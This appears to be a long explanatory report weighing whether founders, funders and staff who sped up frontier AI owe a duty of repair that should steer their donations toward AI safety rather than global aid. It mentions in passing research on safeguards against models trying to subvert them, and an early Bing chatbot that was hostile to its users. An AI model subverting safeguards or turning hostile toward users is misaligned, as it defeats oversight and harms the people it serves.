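# Do people who helped speed up AI owe repair, and should it change which causes they fund?

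## The argument and the ideas it uses

Some of the people who founded, funded or staffed the leading AI companies believed at the time that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Some of them are now very rich and have promised to give away much of their money. Moral philosophers have long asked what people owe for harm they helped to cause, and donors have long asked where a dollar does the most good. Both questions apply to these donors, because having helped to build a dangerous technology might change which causes they should fund.

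Suppose two donors have $10 million each. Ruth got hers by selling some of her shares in a company she co-founded, which builds advanced AI models. Daniel made his from a chain of garden centres. They have read the same evidence, agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is, and know equally much about giving money away. Each is choosing between funding work that makes AI less dangerous and buying mosquito nets for places with malaria. If only results matter, it is hard to see why they should choose differently, since a net costs the same whoever pays for it. Yet it is also natural to think that Ruth, unlike Daniel, has something to put right.

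Real donors face Ruth's choice. All seven co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In early 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, those pledges were worth about $37.8 billion in total, according to *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* from the AI news site Transformer. Transformer expected the money to go to AI safety groups, political campaigns and, through charity advisers, bed nets.

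Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, build the most capable models of their time. In this report, a contributor is anyone who founded, funded or worked for such a company, or whose research sped up the development of its models. The word does not by itself imply blame, and it covers both a billionaire founder and an engineer who stayed for six months.

AI safety funding is money that donors give to lower the risk of catastrophe from AI, through research, policy or advocacy. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving has funded such work for about ten years. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes its grants for tests of whether models could help with hacking or biological attacks, research on keeping safeguards effective when a model tries to subvert them, policy research on securing AI hardware, and courses for people entering the field. Coefficient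 Giving estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to climate work in 2023 as to AI safety in 2024, which implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety.

Global aid is money for health and income in poor countries. *Our Top Charities*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, lists four programmes that each save a life for an estimated $3,500 to $5,500: malaria medicine, malaria nets, vitamin A supplements and cash incentives for childhood vaccination. At $5,500 per life, the estimate for nets, $10 million would save about 1,800 lives. If Ruth gives that money to AI safety because she owes repair, she gives up the chance to save those lives. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a departing staff member who had worked on very large-scale risks describes a dinner with global health colleagues as a reminder of "where every dollar that went to my work wasn't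 going".

### Five premises

The case for treating Ruth differently has five steps, and a later section takes up each.

1. Contributors raised the risk of a catastrophe from AI, chiefly through acceleration, which means making powerful AI arrive earlier than it otherwise would have. (See "What safety-minded founders, funders and staff did, and how much it sped up AI".)
2. People who raise such a risk take on a remedial duty, or duty of repair: a duty to prevent, undo or make up for a harm or risk because of their own connection to it. (See "When past contribution creates a duty of repair". The sections on profits and on communities and foundations ask who else might owe something.)
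3. AI safety funding is a way to carry out that duty. (See "What counts as repair before the harm has happened".)
4. For the person who owes it, repair comes before an equal amount of good done elsewhere, and before a somewhat larger amount too. (See "Whether repair outranks doing more good".)
5. The extra weight is large enough, compared with the gap between the causes, to change which one the contributor should fund first. (See "How far the duty can move a ranking of causes".)

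If all of this is right, then in some cases Ruth should fund AI safety while Daniel, who has the same money and beliefs, should buy nets.

None of the steps is absurd, but any one of them can fail even if the others hold. Perhaps a less careful rival would have built the same models in the same month, in which case Ruth added no risk and has nothing to repair. Perhaps she did add some risk, but she acted in good faith on the best evidence anyone had, and good faith is enough to excuse her. Or perhaps she owes repair, but the available grants don't provide it because the research they pay for does little to reduce the risk, or even helps companies build stronger models faster.

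But if Ruth did raise the risk, owes repair, and can make that repair by donating, then she has a reason to fund AI safety that Daniel lacks. So far that reason may be weak, and a more urgent need can outweigh even a real duty. For example, someone with a duty to return a borrowed book can be right to miss the library's closing time to drive a neighbour to hospital.

How much the duty changes also depends on how Ruth already compares the two causes. Suppose the duty of repair makes a dollar for AI safety count double for her. If she already thinks that dollar does more good than a dollar for nets, she would fund AI safety anyway, and so would Daniel. If she thinks nets do fifty times as much good, she would still fund nets. The duty changes her choice only if she thinks nets do more good, but less than twice as much. A contributor can therefore owe a great deal of repair and still fund the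 same causes as everybody else.

### Reasons that depend on who you are

Someone burning leaves lets the fire spread to a neighbour's shed, and a passer-by sees it. Both have a reason to fetch water, because there may be a person inside. This reason is agent-neutral, meaning that everyone in a position to help shares it. The person who was burning leaves has a further reason, which is that they started the fire. The passer-by doesn't share this second reason, which is agent-relative because it depends on who you are or what you did.

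Thomas Nagel drew this line in 1970, and Derek Parfit later gave the two sides their present names. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains, Nagel's test is to write the reason out as a general rule about any person p and any act A, and then to see whether p turns up in the condition. The entry's example is a phone call to a friend. If the rule is that p has a reason to do whatever will make someone happy, a call to a stranger would serve as well, and the reason is agent-neutral. If the rule is that p has a reason to do whatever will make p's friend happy, it is agent-relative. For the fire, the two rules are:

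- If A will put out a dangerous fire, then p has a reason to do A.
- If A will put out a dangerous fire that p started, then p has a reason to do A.

The words "that p started" make Ruth's reason agent-relative. The rule is still universal, because it applies to anyone who starts a fire, so her reason is not a matter of taste or private guilt. Daniel would have the same reason if he had done what she did.

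In Philip Pettit's version of the test, a reason is agent-relative if stating it in full requires a pronoun that refers back to the person who has it, as with the reason to do something because *you* promised to. This version leaves out the general rule. Philosophers disagree about which definition is best, partly because some of them doubt that morality consists of general rules at all. Both tests give the same answer for the leaf-burner.

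The distinction matters here because some moral theories recognise only agent-neutral reasons as fundamental. One form of utilitarianism, for example, holds that people ought to do whatever promotes welfare, no matter whose. On that view, Ruth's history cannot matter in itself. It might matter indirectly, say if a general practice of paying for the risks you create made people more careful about creating them, but then the case for repair would depend on whether it had better results than nets. Anyone who thinks Ruth's past matters in itself has to accept some agent-relative reasons.

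Accepting duties of repair leaves open how strong they are. A second shed might be burning down the road, for reasons unrelated to the leaf-burner, who has time to reach only one. If each shed holds one person, it seems plausible that the leaf-burner should go to the fire they started. If the second shed holds two people, opinions will differ. If it holds two hundred, it is very hard to believe that having started the other fire should decide where the leaf-burner goes. Whether someone who owes repair should put it first depends on where between one and two hundred the answer changes. The fire is also a simpler case than AI because it is already burning and one person lit it.

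### How donors usually rank causes

A cause ranking orders problems by how strong a donor's reasons are to spend the next dollar on each. Those reasons could be of any kind, but the donors and advisers who rank causes most carefully consider only the good done per dollar. GiveWell's *How we work, #1* (2023) compares a programme that saves a life for $50,000 with one that does so for $5,000. The same gift saves ten times as many people in the cheaper programme.

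To compare different kinds of benefit, Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* uses a common unit, the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A dollar for someone who earns $500 a year counts as 100 units, and a year of healthy life as about 100,000. For most grants, the organisation wants at least 2,000 units per dollar, or about one year of healthy life for every $50. Uncertain projects can qualify, because a 10% chance of 30,000 units per dollar counts the same as a near-certain 3,000.

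In one worked example, Coefficient Giving staff assessed a cheap scanner for detecting lead in paint. They estimated the chance of each step between the prototype and less lead on the market, then multiplied these through to get an estimate of about 23,000 years of healthy life for $350,000, well above its bar for funding. Coefficient Giving tries to shift money between causes until the last dollar does about the same expected good in each. Its detailed methods are for health and income. Estimates for AI safety are rougher because they depend on how likely a catastrophe is and how far a grant would reduce that likelihood.

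A donor who is still choosing among whole problems may not be able to make such a calculation. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* therefore uses three stand-ins: how many people a problem affects and how badly (importance), how little attention it gets from others (neglectedness), and whether more money would lead to progress (tractability). Lead poisoning did well on all three. It causes over 1.5 million deaths a year, and before 2024 it drew only $10 million to $15 million a year in philanthropy.

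The method ranks problems by how much good a dollar would do, regardless of who caused them. It would rank lead exposure exactly as high for a retired manufacturer of lead paint as for a retired dentist, because a dollar from either would do the same good. The method leaves open whether the manufacturer has some other reason to care about lead.

Coefficient Giving warns donors against letting personal connection pick their causes, but this is only a partial reply to Ruth. Its examples are attachments, such as an inspiring teacher, a relative's cancer or a moving story on the news. A donor can set these aside without wronging anyone, whereas someone who owes a debt is not free to drop it when a better use for the money turns up. The warning still has some force, since guilt, like grief, can distort a donor's judgement about which grants work. The question also arises for Coefficient Giving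 itself, which made a grant to OpenAI in 2017 under its old name, Open Philanthropy.

### Working at an AI company now

A louder argument concerns whether anyone should work for these companies today. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a researcher named Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the danger, and that two current employees had confirmed some of the warning. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. The usual defence of staying is that somebody will build superpowerful AI, so it should be the company most likely to do so safely.

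That argument is about what a person should do next, while the duty of repair is about what they owe for things already done, and the two questions can have different answers. Ruth might be right to stay at her company, because she makes it more careful than it would be without her, and still owe repair for the years in which she sped the field up. She might instead decide that nobody should work there any longer and yet owe nothing, because her own early work made no difference. Resigning would not fulfill a duty of repair either, just as the leaf-burner would not put out the burning shed by giving up bonfires. The two questions do overlap in one case, when a contributor goes on accelerating AI while donating, because that person may be adding to what they owe as fast as their donations reduce it.

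### Where the parts come from

No published text appears to make the whole argument. Its parts come from separate debates, most of which are not about donors in Ruth's position.

Research on responsibility for AI tends to concern companies and governments. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all of 24 risks. The survey defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a high rating may mean that developers caused a problem or merely that they are best placed to fix it. The difference between those two meanings is the central issue for Ruth. A company's responsibility also does not pass automatically to each person who founded it or worked for it.

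*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) distinguishes four responses to harm: halting it, restoring the harmed party to their earlier state, compensating them, and acting before the harm occurs. In this scheme, AI safety funding is prevention, and "repair" means only restoration. The duty of repair in the five premises is broader and includes all four responses.

Offsetting means pairing a harmful or risky act with another that removes or balances the harm. Writers on offsetting come closer to putting a price on the duty to repair. They disagree about the practice itself. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reason, and the *Moral offsetting* page on its discussion site, the EA Forum, lists a 2016 post whose title calls offsetting antithetical to the movement. Philosophers have a similar dispute about carbon offsets. Dickens (2025),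 in *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?*, estimated that a customer would have to give AI safety charities $0.87 for every dollar spent on a chatbot subscription, but expressly declined to say whether offsetting is ethical. The estimate is for customers, whose money helps a company grow. It does not show what a founder owes, or whether a founder should repair the harm before doing more good elsewhere.

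People discussing Anthropic's money in public have given other reasons for the same donations. The philosopher Leif Wenar told Transformer that he would be very enthusiastic if the company's staff used their wealth "to make their own industry better", because it is the field they know best. This argument from expertise would apply equally to an expert who had never helped speed up AI. In a letter that Fortune (2026) covered in January alongside the founders' pledges, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried instead that wealth could become concentrated enough to break society. A founder with that worry might well give to the poor.

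Some philosophers of giving regard certain donations as repayments. Kant thought that people who are rich through injustice may owe alms to the poor as reparation and deserve no credit for generosity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philanthropy* (2024). Chiara Cordelli, a present-day philosopher in the same tradition, argues that whatever donors hold beyond what they would have under just institutions is not morally theirs, and that they have no discretion over how to spend it. She thinks it should go to the worst-off members of society rather than to the problem it came from. A founder who applied her argument to an AI fortune could therefore accept that the money is a debt and still have no special reason to spend it on AI safety.

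## What safety-minded founders, funders and staff did, and how much it sped up AI

The first of the five premises is a claim about history. Most of what the contributors did is on the public record. It is much harder to say whether they made powerful AI arrive earlier, because that depends on what Google, OpenAI's other staff and everyone else would have done without them.

### Money for OpenAI and Anthropic

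In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit little more than a year old. It spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so it spent a little over $30 million in total. One year of the grant therefore equalled about a third of OpenAI's 2017 spending.

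Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that it cared less about the money than about the partnership that came with it. Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee the company's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI capable of transforming society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on risk. It also expected general support for OpenAI to do good in itself, and did not discuss in its explanation the chance that the money would make AI arrive sooner. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's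 sister Daniela.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board after Daniela Amodei helped start a rival company. In November 2023 the board, which included Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat.

The rival was Anthropic, which announced its first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021 (Anthropic 2021). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had earlier bought a stake of about 1% in DeepMind, led the round. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also took part. About a year later, when it had around 40 staff, Anthropic announced a second round of $580 million, led by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His companies invested about $500 million of that for non-voting shares. FTX collapsed later in 2022,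 and Bankman-Fried turned out to have been spending his customers' deposits.

*One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) excerpts a New York Times article from the day Anthropic went public. In it, Moskovitz says that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, invested "to promote safety, not racing". He thinks Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. In early 2025 the couple moved their stake to a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from selling it. His statement does not show whether his money changed anything.

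### Research at OpenAI

The research began with a safety project. In June 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Tom Brown, Jan Leike and others published a way to train AI on human preferences, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People pick the better of two samples of a system's behaviour. A second model learns from these choices to predict what people will like, and the system trains to score well on those predictions. In the first experiments people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. Christiano wanted the method as a base for harder safety research, but it also makes a model better at doing what customers ask, which makes every AI company's products easier to sell.

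Amodei's group then wanted a language model good enough to talk with people about human values. They built GPT-2 (2019) with Alec Radford, who had led the work on the first GPT. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and as it got better at predicting the next word, it got better at other language tasks. OpenAI held back some of the code for about nine months, but it had already described the method, so a rival could train a similar model. According to the journalist Karen Hao, whose book is the main public account of these years, a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 persuaded Bill Gates, the last doubter at Microsoft, before the company invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019.

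In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Brown, Amodei and colleagues published a paper on scaling laws, which found that language models improve along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data and computing power. A company could now forecast how much better a bigger model would be before paying to train it, which makes a very large expense easier to approve.

GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. Hao reports that Amodei pressed to train it on all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, when a few dozen chips counted as a lot, and that some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Rivals learned from GPT-3 that the scaling curve held at a size nobody had tried, and outside developers could check for themselves once OpenAI gave them access that June.

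Safety-minded researchers did this as part of their main work. Four of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote the scaling-laws paper, and when Anthropic announced its first funding, it listed scaling laws, GPT-3 and learning from human feedback among its team's earlier work.

Many more people contributed by taking jobs at these companies. Career advisers in the effective altruism movement encouraged engineers to apply, and they still list vacancies at Anthropic, though only those with some connection to safety. That filter is loose, because a company can move someone who joined for safety work onto its products.

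### Founding a competitor

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to build a company that more clearly put safety first (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). A new company can speed up AI by building stronger models than anyone else would have built, or by pushing other companies to move faster.

At first Anthropic tried to avoid both. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. It began to offer Claude more widely only after ChatGPT came out and the gap between Claude and public models narrowed. But by April 2023 it was telling investors it needed about $1 billion over 18 months to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available. In October 2024 it released an agent that could operate a computer, ahead of its main rivals. It was worth $1.75 trillion at the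 end of its first day on the stock market, in November 2026. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as now losing the allies who helped to make it.

### The case that they brought ChatGPT forward by years

Remmelt Ellen, who has supported research teams at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people entering the field, gave one of the harshest readings of this record in 2025. He argued that Amodei and his circle had in effect been moderate accelerationists from the beginning. He guessed that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles. He said his analysis was not balanced. He wrote the case against Anthropic because its staff had already made the case for it, and he left out many qualifications and other good the company's people had done.

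Ellen's argument depends on whether anyone else was ready to spend the money. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind all the GPT models. After GPT-3, its head of AI research urged colleagues to pool their computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders did not act on this until ChatGPT frightened them. Researchers at Meta asked for similar resources, but their managers weren't interested. Chinese companies treated large language models as one more research topic. Hao, Ellen's source for much of this, concludes that even in Silicon Valley nobody else put unlimited sums into scaling before ChatGPT.

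On this account, the push for language models inside OpenAI came largely from Amodei, and many colleagues doubted that they would lead anywhere. If his group had held back, GPT-2 might not have impressed Gates, Microsoft might not have invested, and OpenAI might have lacked the computers for GPT-3. Ellen thinks OpenAI might even have failed, since it was a nonprofit paying very high salaries while it tried one unprofitable direction after another. He adds that Open Philanthropy's grant helped keep it going after Elon Musk, its largest backer, left.

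The evidence about Google, Meta and China strongly suggests that ChatGPT shifted a great deal of money, and that many companies with the talent to build something like it had chosen not to. The evidence about OpenAI is weaker. Ellen himself points out that Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling work, that Radford co-led it, and that Altman was eager to make the biggest bet available. None of them needed Amodei to tell them that larger models might work, although without him they might have tried a smaller one first.

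### What the contributors reply

Tallinn replied to Ellen that Anthropic's founders would certainly have raised as much money without him, perhaps on better terms, because well-known AI researchers find investors easily. As he understood it, they turned to people like him because they did not want the profit motive of ordinary venture capital to shape their early strategy. He said sympathetic investors might have helped them recruit, but he was unsure. Ellen largely conceded the point about money, accepting that the founders could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway.

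So Tallinn's investment probably made little difference to whether Anthropic existed. His approval may have mattered more than his money. An engineer worried about AI could be reassured that Tallinn, of all people, had backed the company, and Tallinn agreed that the risk of signalling approval had made him hesitate. He does not claim to know that investing was right, but a world in which he had declined does not look obviously better to him. It is harder to argue that FTX's investment made little difference, because its $500 million was four times the whole of the first round and came months before ChatGPT set off a rush of investment in the field.

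Karnofsky's defence of the OpenAI grant does not depend on whether someone else would have provided the money. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, he conceded that faster progress is bad if all else is equal, since it leaves less time to prepare. But he did not think all else was equal, because in his view OpenAI had set some useful precedents and took the risks of advanced AI more seriously than the company he would expect in its place. He said the grant was a separate matter, because much of its purpose was to give Open Philanthropy a part in OpenAI's early decisions.

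Whether that was a good trade depends on how much the grant sped up the race and how much it focused OpenAI on alignment, and both are unknown. One defender of the grant imagined that it had sped up the race by 0.001% and made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, which would be a good trade. He thought the money mattered much less than the people. He guessed that OpenAI staff with effective altruist motives had brought advanced AI forward by between six months and three years, though he noted that most of them didn't work there because of the grant. The trade looks worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's staff and investors reversed the board's most important decision, which was to fire Sam Altman. But nobody could have known in 2017 that the board would fail in that way.

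Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, still defends the work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He thinks researchers needed to try the simplest way of aligning a model before they could make progress on its flaws, and several more ambitious safety proposals build directly on it. He also doubts that RLHF increased profits much. He argues that training a model to imitate good examples works nearly as well, and that someone would have developed RLHF anyway once it became commercially important.

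Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed sharply. ChatGPT had just become the fastest-growing consumer product in history, and he thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had led to something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He also knew of no capabilities-focused company that had built its own RLHF system in the two and a half years since GPT-3, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Christiano replied that ChatGPT was also different because it was a free chat program that anyone could use, and because the underlying model had improved a good deal since 2020. Habryka later pointed to the version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that was hostile to its users in early 2023. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, which would suggest that the substitutes for RLHF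 were not good enough to sell. Others thought Microsoft had just trained it badly.

### Would someone else have built it?

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* offers the most careful evidence on this, from case studies of GPT-3 and similar models. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Meta finished a deliberate replication, OPT-175B, after 23 months. At first sight, this suggests that OpenAI sped up AI by only seven months, because a rival caught up that soon.

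But DeepMind knew about OpenAI's work. Geoffrey Irving had moved there from OpenAI's safety team in October 2019, and Hao reports that he brought a memo arguing for larger language models. Irving told Rethink Priorities that colleagues had started scaling up before GPT-3 came out, and that GPT-3 then gave DeepMind a further push. Seven months is therefore how long DeepMind took to follow OpenAI. It might have taken longer to get there first, and longer still without Irving. An estimate of what would have happened if all the safety-minded researchers had stayed out must also exclude some of their likely replacements, who were safety-minded too.

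Rethink Priorities also tried to work out when a model like GPT-3 would have been due, using three clues:

- The general trend in computing power used for training pointed to June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3 appeared.
- The same trend pointed to July 2020, only two months after, once allowance was made for the fact that leading models often use ten times as much computing power as the trend.
- A researcher who had trained large models thought GPT-3 had pushed other companies in this direction about a year early, which suggests May 2021.

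Weighting these clues at 30%, 50% and 20% gives an average of 11 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 5 to 17 months. That interval looks too narrow, since the clues range from 2 to 25 months, and Rethink Priorities says it should probably be wider. It thinks the most likely reason for the early arrival is that OpenAI was willing to spend more on computing than anyone else, which fits Hao's account of Amodei asking for every chip in the building.

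This evidence suggests that OpenAI as a whole sped up large language models by perhaps a year, and that Amodei's group was responsible for a good part of that. Ellen's "at least a few years" would be right only if Google and DeepMind had otherwise gone on hesitating for years while computing got cheaper and their own researchers kept asking to scale up. That could have happened, but the evidence for it is mostly that they hesitated for two years after GPT-3. The next section discusses whether it excuses anyone that others would have done the same.

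### From dates to added risk

To say how much risk a contributor added, one needs to know when powerful AI arrives given what they did, when it would have arrived otherwise, and how much more dangerous its arrival becomes for each year of preparation that the world loses. The simplest calculation is then:

added risk = years of acceleration × added risk per lost year

Suppose, for illustration, that each year by which powerful AI arrives sooner adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people. Someone who brought it forward by a month would have added about 0.08 of a percentage point, or nearly 7 million expected deaths (the probability multiplied by the number of people killed). Someone who brought it forward by three days would have added about 660,000. Under this assumption, even a small effect matters, so to answer the argument a contributor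 would have to show that their effect was close to zero or that the good they did outweighed it.

The published estimates of acceleration range from days to years, but they do not all answer the same question.

| Whose estimate | What they imagine away | What would have come later | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellen | OpenAI's existence | A product like ChatGPT | At least a few years |
| A defender of the 2017 grant | Staff with effective altruist motives at OpenAI | Advanced AI | 6 months to 3 years |
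| Rethink Priorities | GPT-3's publication | Google's and DeepMind's scaling of language models | 6 months (90% interval: 1 to 18) |
| Habryka | The investment and racing that followed ChatGPT | Advanced AI | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | Advanced AI | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017 to 2020 | Powerful AI | A few days |

Much of the spread comes from the second column. Christiano could have brought AI forward by a few days and OpenAI by a year; the two estimates are compatible. Christiano calls his figure a wild guess, but it matches his estimate that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over about three years, since 0.3% of three years is a little over three days. He puts himself among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI in that period, though outside the top ten. If he is roughly right, an ordinary engineer who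 stayed for six months probably brought AI forward by hours or less.

The third column matters too, because time gained early may not last. If OpenAI had waited a year to build GPT-3, chips would have kept improving, and its engineers could have made up part of the delay by going straight to a much larger model. ChatGPT might then have come a year later, but powerful AI only a few months later. The time gained could also grow, because early success brings in investors who pay for new data centres and chip factories, which speed up later development.

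None of these estimates includes how much risk each lost year adds. Christiano has argued that slow early progress would have left a "hardware overhang", a stock of unused computing power that lets companies scale up suddenly later, when a jump is more dangerous. He also thinks that losing a week in 2018 did little harm, because few people were then working to reduce the risk and most useful safety research needs models close to the dangerous ones. On this view, the early work at OpenAI may have done little harm, or even some good. Ellen replies that buying chips leads manufacturers to make more of them, so racing ahead mostly rebuilds the overhang instead of using it up. He adds that somebody racing with no concern for safety could give the same justification. Nobody has tested either view, and whether the early work did more harm than good depends on which is closer to the truth.

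The estimates also leave out Anthropic's effect since 2021. Karnofsky, who has since joined the company, argued in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025) that AI companies are not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would like to slow down but feels forced to keep up. If the others race because they want to, one more competitor adds little pressure. But Anthropic could speed them up by showing them what works and what customers will pay for, as GPT-3 and ChatGPT did.

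Amodei now describes Anthropic as a company that holds itself back. Huamani reports that on the day Anthropic went public, Amodei compared recent progress to a car that can suddenly go 200 miles an hour when its driver is used to 60. He said Anthropic was choosing to drive at about 90 while it worked out how to go faster safely, which is still 50% faster than before. Anthropic's effect on when advanced AI arrives depends on how fast other companies would be moving if it had never existed, and Amodei gave no figure for that.

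## When past contribution creates a duty of repair

Even if some contributors caused powerful AI to arrive days or months sooner, we need a moral principle to conclude that they owe repair. The principles that might apply come from work on broken promises, global poverty, polluted rivers and a damaged dock. None of that work is about AI companies, so this section applies its ideas to AI by analogy.

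### Three accounts of where the duty comes from

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) listed several kinds of "prima facie duty", meaning a feature that makes an act a duty unless something weightier counts against it. Two examples are keeping a promise and reparation, which is making up for something one did earlier. Ross denied that reparation was just one more way of doing as much good as possible.

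Ross described what triggers reparation in two ways. In his list of duties, it is "a previous wrongful act". A few pages later, it is "the infliction of injuries on others", with no mention of wrongdoing. The difference matters a lot to contributors because many of them acted in good faith. Ross also thought people could owe reparation for an unjust system they had "not indeed created, but taken part in and assented to". This comes close to describing someone who joined an AI company years after its founding.

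The political philosopher David Miller separates three meanings of "responsible". People are causally responsible for something if it happened partly because of what they did. They are morally responsible if they deserve blame for it. They are remedially responsible if they have a duty of repair that other people do not share equally. If a toddler knocks over a candle and burns a neighbour's fence, the toddler is causally responsible and perhaps nobody is to blame, but the parents should still pay for the fence.

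Brooks quotes Miller as finding it "morally intolerable" to let suffering continue when someone could relieve it. To decide who must act, Miller looks for connections between people and the problem. Dzah's thesis on the theory lists six: causal responsibility, moral responsibility, responsibility for the outcomes of one's decisions, benefit, capacity to help, and community. Ruth, the founder, has several of these connections to AI risk, but Daniel, the garden-centre owner, has the same capacity to pay. She differs from him in what she did and perhaps in what she gained, which the next section discusses.

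In *Applying the contribution principle*, Christian Barry (2005) describes a widely held view that people must address or prevent severe poverty abroad in so far as they have contributed to it. This contribution principle does not mention blame. The words "in so far as" suggest that people who contributed more owe more. Because the principle covers prevention, it can also apply to a catastrophe that has not happened.

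### When contributing is not enough

In *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility*, Jubb (2012) doubts that contributing to a harm always creates a special duty. He imagines a new supermarket that undercuts small local shops. Residents switch to it one by one until the shops close, and the shopkeepers may fall into poverty. Every resident who switched contributed to a serious harm, yet it seems wrong to make them in particular pay for it. Jubb thinks the whole society should provide a safety net, and that people who never shopped at the supermarket should help pay for it.

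Compare two factories that poison a river. Here it seems obvious that the owners should pay. Jubb explains the difference by asking what each person could reasonably complain about if they had to bear the cost. People have a strong interest in controlling what they become liable for, so he would make contributors pay only under three conditions:

- They could have avoided contributing at fairly low cost. Factory owners can choose how to get rid of waste, but shoppers would have to trace the effects of everything they buy.
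- They can pay without ruin. Someone who wrecks a very expensive art collection may not owe its full price if paying would take away their freedom to choose a job.
- Making them pay would not scare people away from valuable activities. If doctors had to cover the full cost of every mistake, they would refuse risky operations and their patients would suffer.

Contributors to AI look more like the factory owners than the shoppers. A leading AI researcher could have earned a good living elsewhere, and a founder with billions can give away a great deal without hardship. The third condition is harder to judge. If people who join AI companies to make them safer must later pay for the companies' risks, some careful people will stay away and less careful people will take their jobs. But it might be good if the prospect of paying made people hesitate to found another competitor. The worry about deterring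 people is therefore a better reason to excuse safety researchers than to excuse founders.

Jubb adds that in a company, each person's work depends on everyone else's, so it may be impossible to divide the results into individual contributions. He also thinks contribution is the wrong thing to measure. His example is an incompetent concentration camp guard, who might let more prisoners escape than whoever would have had the job instead. The guard's contribution is negative, but nobody would excuse him, because he took the role and tried to perform it. Likewise, Jubb thinks a chief executive answers for what a company does because of the power of the position.

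On this view, an engineer at an AI company would not owe less for being bad at the job, and a founder would owe something simply for being a founder. The analogy is imperfect because harm was the purpose of the camp. An AI company aims to build powerful models, which an engineer can want without wanting any harm, and the risk of catastrophe is a side effect that many of its staff are trying to reduce. Jubb doesn't work out how to divide a debt among the members of an organisation. If he is right, people inside AI companies may still owe repair, but how much they owe cannot depend only on how many days each of them sped up AI by.

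### "Someone else would have done it"

Many contributors can say that a rival would have built the same thing anyway. *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* (Barry 2019), which defends a book Barry wrote with Gerhard Øverland, offers a simple case for testing this excuse. Ten people, acting independently, each tip a load of waste into a river, and the waste kills Sally, who lives downstream. Any five loads would have been enough to kill her, so philosophers call her death overdetermined.

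Barry thinks each of the ten contributed to Sally's death, because each belonged to the group that actually caused it. Each can truthfully say, "Sally would have died whatever I did." But if that excuse works for one of them, it works for all ten, and then nobody owes anything for a death that ten people caused. Barry thinks we would rightly scoff at the excuse.

Barry accepts that it matters somewhat whether a contribution makes a difference. Suppose Susan, one of the ten, can save two other people by tipping her waste. This seems permissible if Sally will die anyway, but not if she would survive without Susan's load. So the reason not to contribute is weaker when the harm will happen anyway, though Barry thinks it is still much stronger for Susan than for someone who had nothing to do with the river. He thinks Susan would owe compensation even if she tipped the waste to save her job and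 was justified in doing so.

In *Individual contributions to collective harm*, Polkamp (2019) asks why merely belonging to a group that collectively causes harm should be wrong. A group can act wrongly without every member acting wrongly. In her example, Mary drives a gas-guzzling car around the desert for fun. At most, her emissions make a drought a tiny fraction of a degree hotter and a great many people very slightly thirstier. If her membership in the group amounts only to this harm, almost any benefit from the drive could outweigh it.

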